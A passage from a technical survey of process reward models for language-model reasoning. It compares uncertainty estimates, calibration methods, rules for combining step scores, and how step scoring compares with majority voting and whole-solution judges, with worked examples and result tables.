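Li and colleagues also add a penalty proportional to |μ − K/N| × κ, which discourages a high concentration κ when the mean μ differs from the observed share K/N. They prevent the penalty from changing μ. Removing the penalty lowered selection accuracy by about one point on average. But even a perfect mean rarely equals the share observed in 16 rollouts, so the penalty also lowers κ when the only error is sampling error. This makes the resulting standard deviation harder to take literally.

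### Is the concentration informative?

Li and colleagues trained BetaPRM on about 565,000 solutions to problems with images. They used this dataset because it was the only public one they knew of that recorded the number of successful rollouts. In best-of-16 selection on four benchmarks, BetaPRM beat a standard PRM by 1.3 to 3.4 points on average, depending on the underlying model. It was about as good as the standard PRM at finding wrong steps.

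The gain may not come entirely from better scores. The standard PRM ranked solutions by their average step score, while BetaPRM also subtracted a penalty for steps whose standard deviation was above a cut-off. Li and colleagues chose the penalty size and cut-off from 15 combinations, and they don't describe a separate set of problems used to choose them.

In a more direct test, Li and colleagues replaced the learned uncertainty with √(μ(1 − μ)), which can be calculated from an ordinary PRM's score, and used each version to decide where to allocate further samples. Learned uncertainty led to higher accuracy in all eight combinations of model and benchmark, and used fewer tokens in seven. On MathVision with InternVL2.5-8B, for example, accuracy was 26.0% with learned uncertainty and 22.4% with the formula. This is good evidence that BetaPRM's output as a whole is more useful than an ordinary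 PRM's score. But the two versions also used different PRMs, so better estimates of μ could explain some of the difference.

During training, the average concentration dropped and then recovered, while the top tenth of values rose further above the average. The model therefore doesn't give every prefix the same concentration. The paper doesn't report a stronger test, which would check whether prefixes with high concentration have smaller errors.

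An independent comparison suggests that BetaPRM's means aren't better calibrated. *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief*, which proposes BayesianPRM, trained several PRMs from the same model and tested them on four benchmarks with images, using 16 rollouts per prefix.

| PRM | Average ECE | Average Brier score | Best-of-16 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.257 | 0.209 | 55.0% |
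| BetaPRM | 0.286 | 0.225 | 55.7% |
| BayesianPRM | 0.186 | 0.173 | 56.5% |

BetaPRM selected slightly better solutions than the standard PRM, although its scores were further from the measured success rates.

BayesianPRM gives each prefix several scores from separate output heads. A small network estimates which heads are most reliable for that prefix, and a final adjustment shifts weight towards the lower scores to counter optimism. Suppose two equally weighted heads give 0.9 and 0.5, which average 0.7. A moderately strong adjustment, which multiplies each weight by exp(−r/0.2), where r is the head's score, lowers the weighted average to 0.55.

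The adjustment can only work when the heads give different scores. If they all give 0.9, the score stays at 0.9 even if a weaker model would succeed only 30% of the time. The method also doesn't account for which model will continue the trace, so the same adjustment could make the scores too low for a stronger model.

### Uncertainty about a verdict

A generative PRM can critique the same step several times, and disagreement among its verdicts is another sign of uncertainty. *CoT Entropy*, the method in *Uncertainty-Aware Step-wise Verification with Generative Reward Models* for measuring a judge's doubt, takes its name from "chain of thought", another term for written reasoning. It works as follows:

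1. Sample 10 critiques, each ending in a "yes" or "no" to whether the step contains an error.
2. After each critique, record the probabilities of "yes" and "no", rescaled to add up to 1.
3. Combine these probabilities across the critiques.
4. Compute the entropy of the result.

If the combined probability of an error is 0.7, the entropy is 0.61, close to the maximum of 0.69. If the probability is 0.99, the entropy is 0.06. Scores of 0.01 and 0.99 give the same entropy, because entropy measures uncertainty about the verdict, not the chance that the step is wrong.

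The test used Qwen2-Math-72B and 1,152 steps from PRM800K, 129 of which contained errors. The verdict on each step came from a separate critique, and each uncertainty measure was then tested on distinguishing right verdicts from wrong ones.

| Uncertainty measure | AUROC |
|---|---|
| CoT Entropy | 0.680 |
| Similarity of the critiques, by embeddings | 0.661 |
| Random scores | 0.521 |
| Average token log-probability | 0.408 |
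| Asking the model whether its verdict is true | 0.329 |

CoT Entropy did best, but its lead over embedding similarity is smaller than the variation between runs. A more practical test withheld the verifier's least certain verdicts. Detection of wrong steps improved as more verdicts were withheld, and CoT Entropy did best at every cut-off tested. However, an AUROC of 0.68 means that many wrong verdicts still look certain, and the method needs 10 critiques for every step.

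The researchers also split the entropy into uncertainty that remains after each critique, which they treat as aleatoric, and disagreement between critiques, which they treat as epistemic (a gap in the model's knowledge). If the combined probability of an error is 0.5, for example, every critique might end in an even split between "yes" and "no", which is the first kind, or half might end in a confident "yes" and half in a confident "no", which is the second. Disagreement alone identified wrong verdicts almost as well as the total entropy did, and the researchers take this to mean that most of the errors it catches come from missing knowledge. But a model may usually end a critique with a confident verdict regardless of its knowledge, which would also make disagreement the main source of entropy.

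### Calibrating judgments of step correctness

Scores are easier to calibrate against step correctness, because a step's validity doesn't depend on which model continues the trace. Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026), in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, tested a general decision model of about 26 billion parameters that had not been trained on step labels. Given the problem and the steps so far, the model outputs a probability that the latest step is correct, without writing a critique. They averaged its probabilities over both orders of the answer options, because models can favour whichever option comes first.

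They then calibrate the result with a *Platt fit*:

r = σ(a × log(p / (1 − p)) + b)

Here p is the raw probability, and a and b are numbers fitted to labelled examples. Temperature scaling is the special case where b = 0. A negative b can move a score from above 0.5 to below it. For example, with a = 1 and b = −1, a raw score of 0.6 becomes 0.36.

On the 16,548 labelled steps in ProcessBench, the decision model had an AUROC of 0.972. Its ECE was 0.073 before calibration and 0.011 after calibration on 100 labelled solutions, which contain roughly 490 labelled steps. The table compares the decision model with two other scorers after the same calibration. The ordinary judge uses the same 27-billion-parameter base model, but its probabilities come directly from the answer tokens.

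| Scorer, with 100 labelled solutions | AUROC | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision model | 0.972 | 0.011 | 0.041 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 0.954 | 0.012 | 0.051 |
| Ordinary judge | 0.940 | 0.015 | 0.058 |

The Qwen PRM, which badly overestimated success on AIME, has calibrated scores here that closely match how often steps are correct. The problems and the calibration method also differ, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of changing the target from eventual success to step correctness. It does show that the same PRM can be a good source of probabilities for step correctness but a poor one for eventual success.

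Agnihotri and Kapoor argue that ECE alone can't rank such methods. A Platt fit can make even a useless scorer give every step the same score, the overall share of correct steps, which brings ECE to about zero (see the first section). The nearly equal values in the table are consistent with this argument.

They therefore compare methods by the Brier score and the *log-loss*, another name for the cross-entropy loss used to train PRMs. Both are *proper scoring rules*, so a scorer gets the best expected result by giving the true probability. Both also reward a scorer for separating correct steps from incorrect ones. By Brier score, the decision model beat the Qwen PRM in all 20 random splits of the data.

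### When the problems change

Agnihotri and Kapoor also used the decision model to judge final answers, but the calibration didn't always transfer. They fitted a and b on 1,024 answers that four models gave to MATH problems, then kept them fixed while Qwen3-1.7B trained on other MATH problems. Over 25,600 of its answers, ECE was 0.074, about half the ordinary judge's, and the scores were slightly too low.

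On a subset of problems that Qwen3-1.7B mostly failed, the scores were too high instead, averaging 0.28 when 17% of the answers were right. They still ranked the answers well, with an AUROC of 0.89.

A lower share of right answers could explain much of this. In the data used for the fit, 36% of answers were right. If only that share changes on the harder problems, to 17%, and the raw scores separate right answers from wrong ones equally well, the odds that an answer is right should fall to about 0.36 times their previous value. A calibrated score of 0.70 should then become 0.46. With a and b fixed, the calibrated scores can't make this adjustment.

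Accuracy among high-scoring answers also varied by subject. When the raw score was above 0.9, answers were right 87% of the time on MATH and 94% on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam, but only 76% on GPQA's graduate-level science questions and 74% on programming problems. Agnihotri and Kapoor suggest that a model reading code without running it can't foresee every hidden test the code will fail. Refitting a and b on 100 labelled programming answers lowered ECE from 0.142 to 0.090.

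These transfer tests cover only final answers. For single steps, the fitting and test solutions both came from ProcessBench, so an ECE of 0.011 doesn't show how well calibrated the step scores would be on a new subject or on much harder problems.

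## How should the step scores of one trace be combined?

A PRM gives one score per step, but choosing among traces requires one score per trace. How to combine the step scores depends on what they measure. If each score is the chance that a step is valid, it makes sense to multiply the scores or take the lowest. If each score estimates the chance of reaching the right answer, the last one should be enough. Most test results fit this pattern, although the choice of rule often changes accuracy by only a point or two. Multiplying gives short traces an advantage, and both multiplying and taking the lowest score heavily penalize a trace that corrects its own mistake.

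### Five rules

Let r₁, …, r_T be the scores of a trace with T steps. Suppose a PRM gives the four steps of the failed pencil trace scores of 0.97, 0.96, 0.30 and 0.35. The third step adds the discount instead of subtracting it.

| Rule | Formula | Failed pencil trace |
|---|---|---|
| Product | r₁ × r₂ × … × r_T | 0.098 |
| Minimum | lowest of r₁, …, r_T | 0.30 |
| Mean | (r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T) / T | 0.645 |
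| Geometric mean | (r₁ × r₂ × … × r_T)^(1/T) | 0.56 |
| Last step | r_T | 0.35 |

The **product** is the probability that every step is valid, as long as each score is the probability that its step is valid given that all earlier steps are. The steps don't have to be independent, since each probability takes the earlier steps into account. PRM scores don't always meet this condition. If Step 3 were right, "The answer is 45" would be almost certain, but the PRM gives it 0.35 because Step 3 is wrong, so the same mistake lowers the product twice. If the last step scored 0.99 instead, the product would be 0.28.

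Scoring a trace by its **minimum** step score treats one error as enough to spoil the solution. If the scores are well calibrated, the minimum is an upper limit on the chance that every step is valid, because that chance can't be higher than the chance that the weakest step is valid. The minimum ignores every score but the lowest, so a trace whose lowest score is 0.30 gets the same result whether one step or ten have that score.

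With the **mean**, high step scores can offset low ones. Suppose one trace has 19 steps scored 0.97 and one scored 0.05, while another has 20 steps scored 0.90. The first trace's mean is 0.92, slightly higher than the second's, even though it contains a step that is almost certainly wrong.

The **geometric mean** corrects the product for length. It is the score that would give the same product if every step had it, so it ranks traces of equal length exactly as the product does. Very low scores lower it more than they lower the ordinary mean. The trace with the step at 0.05 gets 0.84 and ranks below the trace with 20 steps at 0.90.

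The score of the **last step** summarizes a trace well only if it reflects all the earlier steps. An estimate of eventual success does, because it depends on the whole trace so far, but a score for the validity of a single step may not. For example, a PRM that judges only whether "The answer is 45" follows from Step 3 could score that final step 0.90, and the last-step rule would then give the failed trace a high score.

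In early work on PRMs, Lightman and colleagues multiplied the step scores, while *Math-Shepherd* took the minimum. The minimum resembles the lowest-window measure of token confidence, and the last step's score resembles the tail measure.

### Why longer traces get lower products

Twenty steps at 0.95 give a product of 0.36, while five steps at 0.85 give 0.44. The product therefore ranks the shorter trace higher, even though each of its steps has a lower score. The other four rules all rank the longer trace higher.

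Multiplying step scores gives longer traces lower totals, which is sometimes right. If each step has a 5% chance of introducing an error, a 20-step solution is flawless only 36% of the time. But the product is misleading when scores fall below 1 for reasons unrelated to errors. A PRM trained on noisy labels may give 0.95 to steps that are almost certainly correct, so each additional correct step lowers the product. For a trace of 469 steps, like those Belkhiter and colleagues measured, the product would be below 0.01 even if every step scored 0.99.

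The product also depends on how the trace is split into steps. Xiong and colleagues got averages of 6.8 and 9.9 steps per trace from two different ways of splitting. If every step scored 0.95, traces of those lengths would have products of about 0.71 and 0.60.

The minimum is less affected by trace length, but it still tends to be lower for longer traces because a PRM has more chances to score a sound step too low. A judge model likewise has more chances to report an error that isn't there.

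Zheng (2026), in *StrictPRMBench*, writes the product and the geometric mean as two cases of one formula:

L = (log r₁ + log r₂ + … + log r_T) / T^α

L ranks traces as the product does when α = 0 and as the geometric mean does when α = 1. The order of the two traces above reverses when α is about 0.17, which is only a slight correction for length. Researchers already knew about this length effect from scoring sequences of words, and Zheng added a measurement of how it affects the choice among solutions.

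### What happens when a step is missing?

A rule that gives short traces an advantage may also reward incomplete ones. Suppose someone deletes a step with score r_k and the other scores stay the same. The changes are then:

- log product: −log r_k
- log geometric mean: (average of the original log scores − log r_k) / (T − 1)

Deleting a step that scored below 1 raises the product, whether or not the argument needed that step. It raises the geometric mean only if the step scored below the original geometric mean. For example, deleting "25% of 36 is 9" from the failed pencil trace raises the product from 0.098 to 0.102 but lowers the geometric mean from 0.56 to 0.47.

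In practice the other scores don't stay the same. A PRM that reads the shortened trace may give lower scores to the steps after the gap, which can cancel the gain. Zheng therefore tested the rules as follows:

1. Collect 32 solutions to a GSM8K or MATH problem from QwQ-32B-Preview, a reasoning model. Score their steps and record which solution each rule selects.
2. Delete a step from one solution so as to leave a gap in the argument, but keep the final answer.
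3. Score the shortened solution again and put it in the pool in place of another candidate.
4. Check whether each rule now selects a different solution.

The test used 847 problems and seven scorers, some of which were ordinary reward models that Zheng adapted to score partial solutions. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often the selection changed under the product than under each of the other rules. The last column leaves out cases where the swap removed a solution that one of the two rules had selected.

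| Product compared with | All cases | Without removed winners |
|---|---|---|
| Geometric mean | +9.6 | +9.9 |
| Minimum | +10.1 | +9.0 |
| Last step | +12.7 | +12.3 |

In the restricted comparison, every selection that changed when switching from the geometric mean to the product went to the solution with the missing step, so the product was more likely to pick an argument with a gap. But rescoring did penalize some gaps. For all seven scorers on both datasets, deleting a needed step raised a solution's product less often than deleting a redundant one.

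The size of the effect depended heavily on the scorer. On GSM8K, the difference between the product and the geometric mean was 26.7 points for one of the adapted reward models but only 0.7 points for Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B. In the restricted comparison, the Qwen PRM's selection changed in 12 of 397 GSM8K cases under the product and in 7 under the geometric mean. For MATH, it changed in 17 of 302 cases under the product and in 11 under the geometric mean. Differences this small could easily be due to chance.

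When no steps were deleted, the product and the geometric mean had nearly the same accuracy. On the original pools, the Qwen PRM picked the right answer to 447 of 500 GSM8K problems under both rules. On MATH, it picked the right answer to 372 of 500 problems with the product and 369 with the geometric mean. The two rules selected different solutions to 121 of the GSM8K problems and 216 of the MATH problems, but in most of these cases both solutions had the right answer.

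Raters also compared solutions directly. In 200 pairs where the rules disagreed after a deletion, a majority preferred the geometric mean's choice 113 times and the product's choice once, and had no preference 84 times. In a separate set of 420 pairs from the original pools, a majority had no preference in 374. The product's weakness thus matters more when someone will read the selected reasoning or train a model on it than when only the answer counts. Since Zheng made the gaps deliberately, the results don't show how often models leave such gaps on their own.

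### Matching the rule to the training labels

Even after correcting for length, the best rule can depend on what the step scores mean. Zhang and colleagues at Qwen compared the product, the minimum and the last step's score for best-of-8 selection. The last score worked clearly better than the other two for several PRMs trained on rollout labels. The product and the minimum worked better for PRMs trained on labels from people or a judge model.

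Their explanation is that each rollout score already estimates the chance of a correct final answer, so multiplying the scores counts the same uncertainty repeatedly. If a model's chance of success stays at 0.6 for ten steps, the product is about 0.006, although the trace still has a 60% chance of ending in the right answer.

Zhang and colleagues used the product of the step scores for every PRM in their earlier comparison of training labels, so the PRM trained on Qwen's rollouts might have done even better with the last step's score.

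However, using only the last score makes a PRM work much like an ORM, because the rollout label for a complete solution only records whether the answer is right. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that this departs from the original purpose of a PRM. Using the minimum can have a similar effect. For four of the open PRMs they examined, the last score was also the lowest in more than 40% of solutions.

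Results outside mathematics fit the same pattern. *VersaPRM* compared the minimum, the mean and the last step's score on college-level questions from 14 subjects, including law and history. The PRM learned first from human labels on mathematics and then from a judge model's labels on all 14 subjects. The minimum did best overall for both best-of-N and score-weighted voting. The comparison didn't include the product.

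*MM-PRM* (2025) gives more direct evidence that labels matter, because it trained the same kind of PRM separately on soft labels and on hard labels from the same rollouts. Each PRM then chose one of 16 solutions to each of 500 school mathematics problems with images. A random choice was right about 34% of the time.

| Labels | Minimum | Product | Mean | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft | 37.4% | 42.0% | 43.0% | 43.4% |
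| Hard | 36.8% | 36.0% | 34.4% | 35.6% |

With soft labels, taking the minimum step score was the worst rule by a wide margin. A low estimate in the middle of a solution may only mean that the hard part was still to come. More surprisingly, taking the maximum worked best. One possible reason is that the chance of success is usually highest near the end of a correct solution, so the maximum is often close to the last step's score. *MM-PRM* didn't report results for using the last step's score in this comparison.

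With hard labels, the minimum beat the mean by 2.4 points, or 12 problems. The difference is small, but the reversal suggests that the best rule for combining step scores can differ even between two kinds of rollout label.

The choice mattered much less in *The Bidirectional Process Reward Model* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2025). Its PRM scores each step twice, once after reading the steps before it and once after reading the later steps in reverse order, and blends the two scores. This PRM was also rollout-trained, with labels from Math-Shepherd. Across 54 combinations of models, training methods and datasets, average accuracy was 47.5% with the mean, 47.3% with the minimum, 47.0% with the product and 45.9% with the maximum. The researchers still chose the minimum, on the principle that a solution is only as strong as its weakest step.

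The near tie between the mean and the minimum contrasts with the 5.6-point gap in *MM-PRM*'s soft-label results. The difference may be partly due to length, since solutions in the bidirectional study averaged only about three steps. With so few steps, a bad step still lowers the mean noticeably, and the product doesn't shrink much. The bidirectional PRM also uses the whole solution when it scores each step, so an error can lower the scores of earlier steps, which makes the choice of combining rule matter less. The study didn't test using the last step's score for the whole trace, so it neither supports nor contradicts the Qwen result.

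The subject may also matter. One false statement about the law can decide a legal question, whereas a model can often recover from a wrong line of algebra. But *VersaPRM* differs from the two rollout-based studies in both subject and labels, so its results can't separate the effect of subject from the effect of labels.

Wang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding the Score*, compared the geometric mean with four less common rules on problems with images. Their PRM was trained on labels that mark each step as correct or incorrect. If a solution's claims about the image look unreliable, their method moves the scores of steps that depend on the image towards 0.5. The table gives best-of-8 accuracy for solutions from two sizes of the same model.

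| Rule | 8 billion parameters | 26 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Geometric mean | 41.7% | 46.8% |
| Position of the first error, as a share of trace length | 41.3% | 46.3% |
| Share of steps scored above 0.5 | 41.0% | 45.8% |
| Longer runs of correct steps earn more | 40.7% | 45.4% |
| Mean with more weight on later steps | 39.5% | 44.0% |

Giving later steps more weight worked worst, as one would expect from the Qwen results for scores of step correctness. But this doesn't test the last-step rule, because the last step of a five-step solution gets only a third of the total weight. The geometric mean also had a built-in advantage over rules that only count correct steps, because it falls when a step's score drops from 0.95 to 0.60, while the step still counts as correct. Wang and colleagues didn't test the product, the minimum or the ordinary mean.

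### What happens when a trace repairs its mistake?

The repaired pencil trace makes a mistake and corrects it in Step 4. Suppose the PRM gives its five steps scores of 0.97, 0.96, 0.30, 0.92 and 0.95. Suppose also that a third trace reaches a wrong answer because of an error that the PRM doesn't clearly detect, and that all four of its steps score 0.72.

| Rule | Failed trace | Repaired trace | Third trace, also wrong |
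|---|---|---|---|
| Product | 0.098 | 0.24 | 0.27 |
| Minimum | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.72 |
| Mean | 0.645 | 0.82 | 0.72 |
| Geometric mean | 0.56 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Last step | 0.35 | 0.95 | 0.72 |

The minimum gives the failed and repaired traces the same score. The product gives the repaired trace a higher score, but only because its steps after the mistake score higher. Under either rule, a trace with a step scored 0.30 cannot score above 0.30, however good its later steps are. Both rules therefore select the third trace, which is wrong, while the other three rules select the repaired one.

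Better step scores don't solve this problem. If a PRM perfectly predicted the repaired trace's chances of success given in the first section (0.95, 0.95, 0.40, 0.98 and 1), the last score would be 1, but the product of its scores would still be 0.35 and the minimum 0.40, even though the trace's answer is certainly right.

Scoring each trace by the position of its first error works even worse here. The mistake is the third of four steps in the failed trace and the third of five in the repaired one, so the failed trace scores 0.75 and the repaired one only 0.60, even though it corrects the mistake.

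The mean and the last step avoid this problem only if the PRM scores the repair correctly, and many PRMs get little or no training on repairs. *VersaPRM*'s labelling instructions allow a good step to correct an earlier mistake, but its training data leaves out everything after the first bad step. Zhang and colleagues at Qwen also removed every step after the first negative label. However, their rollout labels would usually mark a recoverable mistake like Step 3 as positive, so the repair that follows it would stay in the training data. PRMs trained on such labels may therefore score repairs more reliably, but those labels also mark the original mistake as correct.

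## Do step scores predict the final answer better than voting or judging the whole solution?

In the best-known early test, a process reward model (PRM) picked right answers more often than majority voting or an outcome reward model (ORM). PRMs had a smaller lead or none in later tests. In the broadest comparison outside mathematics, the best scorer judged whole solutions. On two recent reasoning models, PRM scores improved majority voting by about a point. Step scores have a clearer advantage at catching faulty reasoning, including reasoning that ends in the right answer.

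### The 2023 result

Lightman and colleagues tested their largest PRM and ORM, both built from GPT-4, on 500 MATH problems. A third GPT-4-based model wrote 1,860 solutions to each problem, and the PRM and ORM each picked one. The PRM picked a correct answer for 78.2% of the problems. The ORM did only slightly better than majority voting, and the PRM's lead over both grew with the number of solutions. Weighting votes by the PRM's scores did not noticeably improve accuracy further.

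They also used exams released after OpenAI had assembled the models' pretraining data, with 100 solutions per question. These included AP exams, which are US tests for advanced high-school students, and the AMC 10 and 12, which are high-school mathematics competitions.

| Exam | Questions | Majority voting | ORM | PRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP Calculus | 45 | 80.0% | 68.9% | 86.7% |
| AP Chemistry | 60 | 71.7% | 68.9% | 80.0% |
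| AP Physics | 45 | 82.2% | 77.8% | 86.7% |
| AMC 10 and 12 | 84 | 32.8% | 49.1% | 53.2% |
| All | 234 | 61.3% | 63.8% | 72.9% |

The PRM did best on every exam. Majority voting beat the ORM on all three AP exams, so the ORM's small overall lead over voting came entirely from the AMC questions, where voting was right only a third of the time.

Lightman and colleagues think the PRM did better because its labels contain more information. Most solutions to a hard problem contain an error somewhere, so learning that the final answer is wrong adds little, while a step label shows where the error is. The two large scorers were trained on different solutions, so the comparison is imperfect, but the PRM also did better in the smaller experiment described earlier, which used identical solutions. Uesato and colleagues had found little difference between training on step labels and training on outcome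 labels for grade-school arithmetic. Lightman and colleagues attribute this to scale, because in their own experiments a few step labels worked about as well as many outcome labels.

PRMs had less room to improve on voting with later solvers. Ding and colleagues, who developed the *SCAN* method for adjusting rollout labels, compared several PRMs on the same eight solutions per problem from Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct. Across four mathematics benchmarks, majority voting averaged 68.7%, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B reached 70.1%, and one PRM trained only on rollout labels tied with voting. At least one of the eight solutions was right for 75.7% of the problems, so the Qwen PRM gained 1.4 of a possible 7.0 points. Its largest gain was on OlympiadBench, from 43.0% to 47.6%, and it gained nothing on GSM8K, where voting already reached 96.9%.

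### Fourteen subjects instead of one

Most of this evidence comes from mathematics. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling*, ran the comparison on MMLU-Pro, using the same 14 subjects as *VersaPRM*. They trained four scorers from the same 14-billion-parameter model:

- an ordinary ORM
- an ordinary PRM, with the lowest step score counting for the solution
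- a generative ORM, which writes a critique of the whole solution before a single verdict
- a generative PRM, which writes a critique with a verdict on each step and stops at the first step it judges wrong

Each generative scorer wrote 10 critiques per solution, and its score was the average probability of a final "yes". Llama-3.1-70B supplied the step labels for training. The table shows accuracy when each scorer chose among 16 solutions.

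| Model that wrote the solutions | Majority voting | ORM | PRM | Generative ORM | Generative PRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3-3B | 48.4% | 61.1% | 60.3% | 65.3% | 59.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 57.5% | 64.9% | 64.9% | 70.0% | 64.3% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 55.0% | 61.9% | 61.3% | 64.6% | 62.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 62.5% | 68.0% | 68.0% | 70.1% | 67.4% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 72.0% | 72.2% | 72.6% | 76.0% | 73.8% |

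The ordinary ORM and PRM were within a point of each other for every model. The generative ORM always did best, beating the next scorer by two to five points, but it was more than 100 times slower than the ordinary scorers.

The PRM's lead over majority voting shrank from 12 points for the weakest model to 0.6 for the strongest. The strongest model had also labelled the PRM's training data, so the PRM may have added little information beyond that model's own votes.

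When Lee and colleagues trained on PRM800K's human labels and tested on mathematics, they got the more familiar result that the ordinary PRM beat the ordinary ORM. The smaller of two ORMs did worse than majority voting. The generative scorers beat both ordinary ones, and the generative ORM did slightly better than the generative PRM.

*ContextPRM* (2025) trains a PRM to judge whether steps fit together coherently, rather than whether each is correct in isolation, and reports consistent gains over majority voting in non-mathematical subjects. This agrees with Lee and colleagues, who also found that PRMs beat voting, but that scoring whole solutions worked as well or better.

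### Does length explain the difference?

Lee and colleagues argue that PRMs do worse on long solutions because errors in the step scores accumulate. They define a scorer's error as the difference between the logarithm of its score for a solution and the logarithm of the true value. For a PRM, they prove that

expected squared error ≥ (σ² − 2kρ) × T

Here T is the number of steps, and σ² is a lower limit on the average variance of the error in a single step. Errors up to k steps apart may partly cancel, and ρ limits how much. If σ² is greater than 2kρ, the lower limit on the error grows in proportion to length. The error of an ORM has a proven upper limit that doesn't depend on length.

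The proof is less decisive than it looks because it assumes that the variance of the ORM's error stays below a fixed limit at every length, which is most of what the proof is meant to show. It also adds up errors in the logarithms of the step scores. This fits scoring a solution by the product of its step scores, but the main experiments used the lowest step score.

The measurements support the argument better for generative PRMs than for ordinary ones. Across the 14 subjects, Lee and colleagues correlated the average number of steps with each scorer's gain over majority voting. The correlation was −0.61 for the generative PRM and −0.06 for the ordinary PRM, compared with 0.40 for the generative ORM and 0.32 for the ordinary ORM.

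Noisy labels are another possible cause. When Lee and colleagues randomly flipped some of PRM800K's labels, the ordinary PRM got much worse at judging solutions. But when they replaced about 60% of the MMLU-Pro step labels with labels from a stronger judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash, the PRM's accuracy at choosing among 16 Llama-3.1-8B solutions rose by one point. The generative ORM had been 4.5 points ahead, so the better labels closed only a small part of the gap.

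### One score per response or one per step?

Scorers can also flag a single response as likely to be wrong. In *Self-Evaluating LLMs for Multi-Step Tasks* (2025), Mavi, Jaroria and Sun tested this on two tasks. In the first, an 11-billion-parameter Llama model solved GSM8K problems with a calculator. In the second, CoQA, the model answered a series of questions about a passage, and later questions often depended on earlier ones. GPT-5 labelled the responses by comparing them with reference answers and steps. In a manual check of 100 samples from each dataset, more than 96% of its labels were right.

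Each method scored the response either as a whole or step by step, using the lowest step score as the response's score. The trained regressor is a Llama model that learned from labelled examples to output a score. The table gives AUROC, with the GSM8K responses judged by their reasoning steps.

| Scorer | GSM8K, whole | GSM8K, steps | CoQA, whole | CoQA, steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's stated confidence | 0.556 | 0.546 | 0.502 | 0.624 |
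| Llama-3.2-11B as judge | 0.586 | 0.676 | 0.522 | 0.613 |
| GPT-4.1-mini as judge | 0.880 | 0.670 | 0.548 | 0.665 |
| Trained regressor | 0.843 | 0.907 | 0.689 | 0.952 |
| Self-certainty | 0.649 | 0.395 | 0.523 | 0.849 |
| Preference-based reward model | 0.450 | not tested | 0.381 | 0.493 |

The regressor did best on both tasks when it scored steps. When set to catch 90% of wrong responses, it also flagged 31% of the right ones on GSM8K and 17% on CoQA, compared with 44% and 73% when it scored whole responses. On a set of questions about clinical notes, step scoring with a regressor reached an AUROC of 0.940, but other researchers can't check this because the data isn't public.

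Step scoring helped every method on CoQA, but the task favours it. A conversation counts as wrong if any of its answers is wrong, and taking the lowest step score applies the same rule. The model got 81.2% of individual answers right but only 16.1% of whole conversations. A whole-response scorer has to detect one bad answer among many good ones. The step-level regressor was also trained on many more labels.

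Results on GSM8K were mixed. GPT-4.1-mini did much worse when it judged steps than when it judged whole solutions, perhaps because wrongly flagging one step is enough to give a sound solution a low score. Self-certainty fell below chance, and Mavi and colleagues suggest that the calculator's output distorts the model's token probabilities. The model's stated confidence was nearly useless for both steps and whole solutions.

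Mavi and colleagues call the last method in the table a PRM, but they trained it on pairs of preferred and rejected responses, and on GSM8K they used only whole responses. Its poor results therefore aren't evidence against PRMs trained on step labels.

Step scoring lost almost all of its advantage on GSM8K when the task was to predict only whether the final answer was correct. The regressor's AUROC was 0.872 with step scores and 0.869 with one score for the whole response. GPT-4.1-mini did best, at 0.895, by judging the whole solution once.

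### Right answers from flawed steps

Accurate step scores can mispredict the final answer when a flawed solution ends in the right answer. Mavi and colleagues found 60 such cases among 879 GSM8K responses, or 6.8%. In one, the problem asked for the sum of two people's ages, and the model made up an age for each person but still got the sum right.

The true rate may be higher. Mavi and colleagues also report that 65.6% of the model's final answers were right, with a "step-level accuracy" of 47.6%. If step-level accuracy is the share of solutions with no wrong steps, at least 18% of solutions reached the right answer despite a wrong step.

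The next table shows how many of the 60 cases each method flagged.

| Scorer | Whole response | Steps |
|---|---|---|
| The model's stated confidence | 3 | 0 |
| Llama-3.2-11B as judge | 8 | 24 |
| GPT-4.1-mini as judge | 30 | 18 |
| Trained regressor | 22 | 36 |
| Self-certainty | 8 | 13 |

Step scoring caught more cases for three of the five methods. These counts don't include false alarms, so a method that flags more responses of every kind would also look better. The best method missed 24 of the 60 cases.

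In ProcessBench, where people marked the errors, Lee and colleagues found that 15.3% of solutions had at least one wrong step but a right final answer. PRMs were particularly bad at predicting that these answers were right, and larger PRMs were worse than smaller ones. ORMs did better. To check that the ORMs weren't just recognizing right answers, Lee and colleagues replaced the intermediate steps with steps from other solutions. Performance dropped sharply, so the ORMs did use the reasoning.

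Lee and colleagues call these cases "aha" solutions, after moments when a model notices its own mistake. But their definition requires only a wrong step and a right answer, so it also covers lucky solutions like the one about ages. As with repaired traces, a low PRM score may still reflect a real error.

### When voting must fail and when a scorer must fail

Majority voting fails when the most frequent answer is wrong, and best-of-N fails when the highest-scoring trace has a wrong answer. Two invented sets of ten attempts at the pencil problem, where the right answer is 27, show both failures.

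| Set | Answer | Votes | Average score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 27 | 4 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| A | 45 | 5 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| A | 36 | 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| B | 27 | 6 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| B | 45 | 3 | 0.60 | 0.96 |
| B | 36 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

In set A, majority voting returns 45 and best-of-10 returns 27. In set B, majority voting returns 27 and best-of-10 returns 45. Voting weighted by the scores returns 27 in both sets because 27 has the higher total score, with 3.2 against 2.5 for 45 in set A and 4.2 against 1.8 in set B.

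Weighted voting has limits too. The right answer beats a wrong one only if

(votes for right answer) × (its average score) > (votes for wrong answer) × (its average score)

When votes are weighted by PRM score and the wrong answer has twice as many votes, the right answer wins only if its traces score more than twice as high on average. A PRM that gives right traces 0.9 and wrong ones 0.6 can't overturn a lead of more than 1.5 to 1.

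Choosing among traces can produce the right answer only if at least one trace contains it. Ma and Zhang (2026), in *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, measured how often this was the case for three open reasoning models on 150 recent competition problems. With 16 responses per problem, majority voting was right 78.4% of the time, and at least one response had the right answer 87.7% of the time. Even a perfect scorer could improve on voting by at most 9.3 percentage points. When the vote was wrong, the right answer was among the responses in 43% of cases (95% confidence interval, 32% to 56%).

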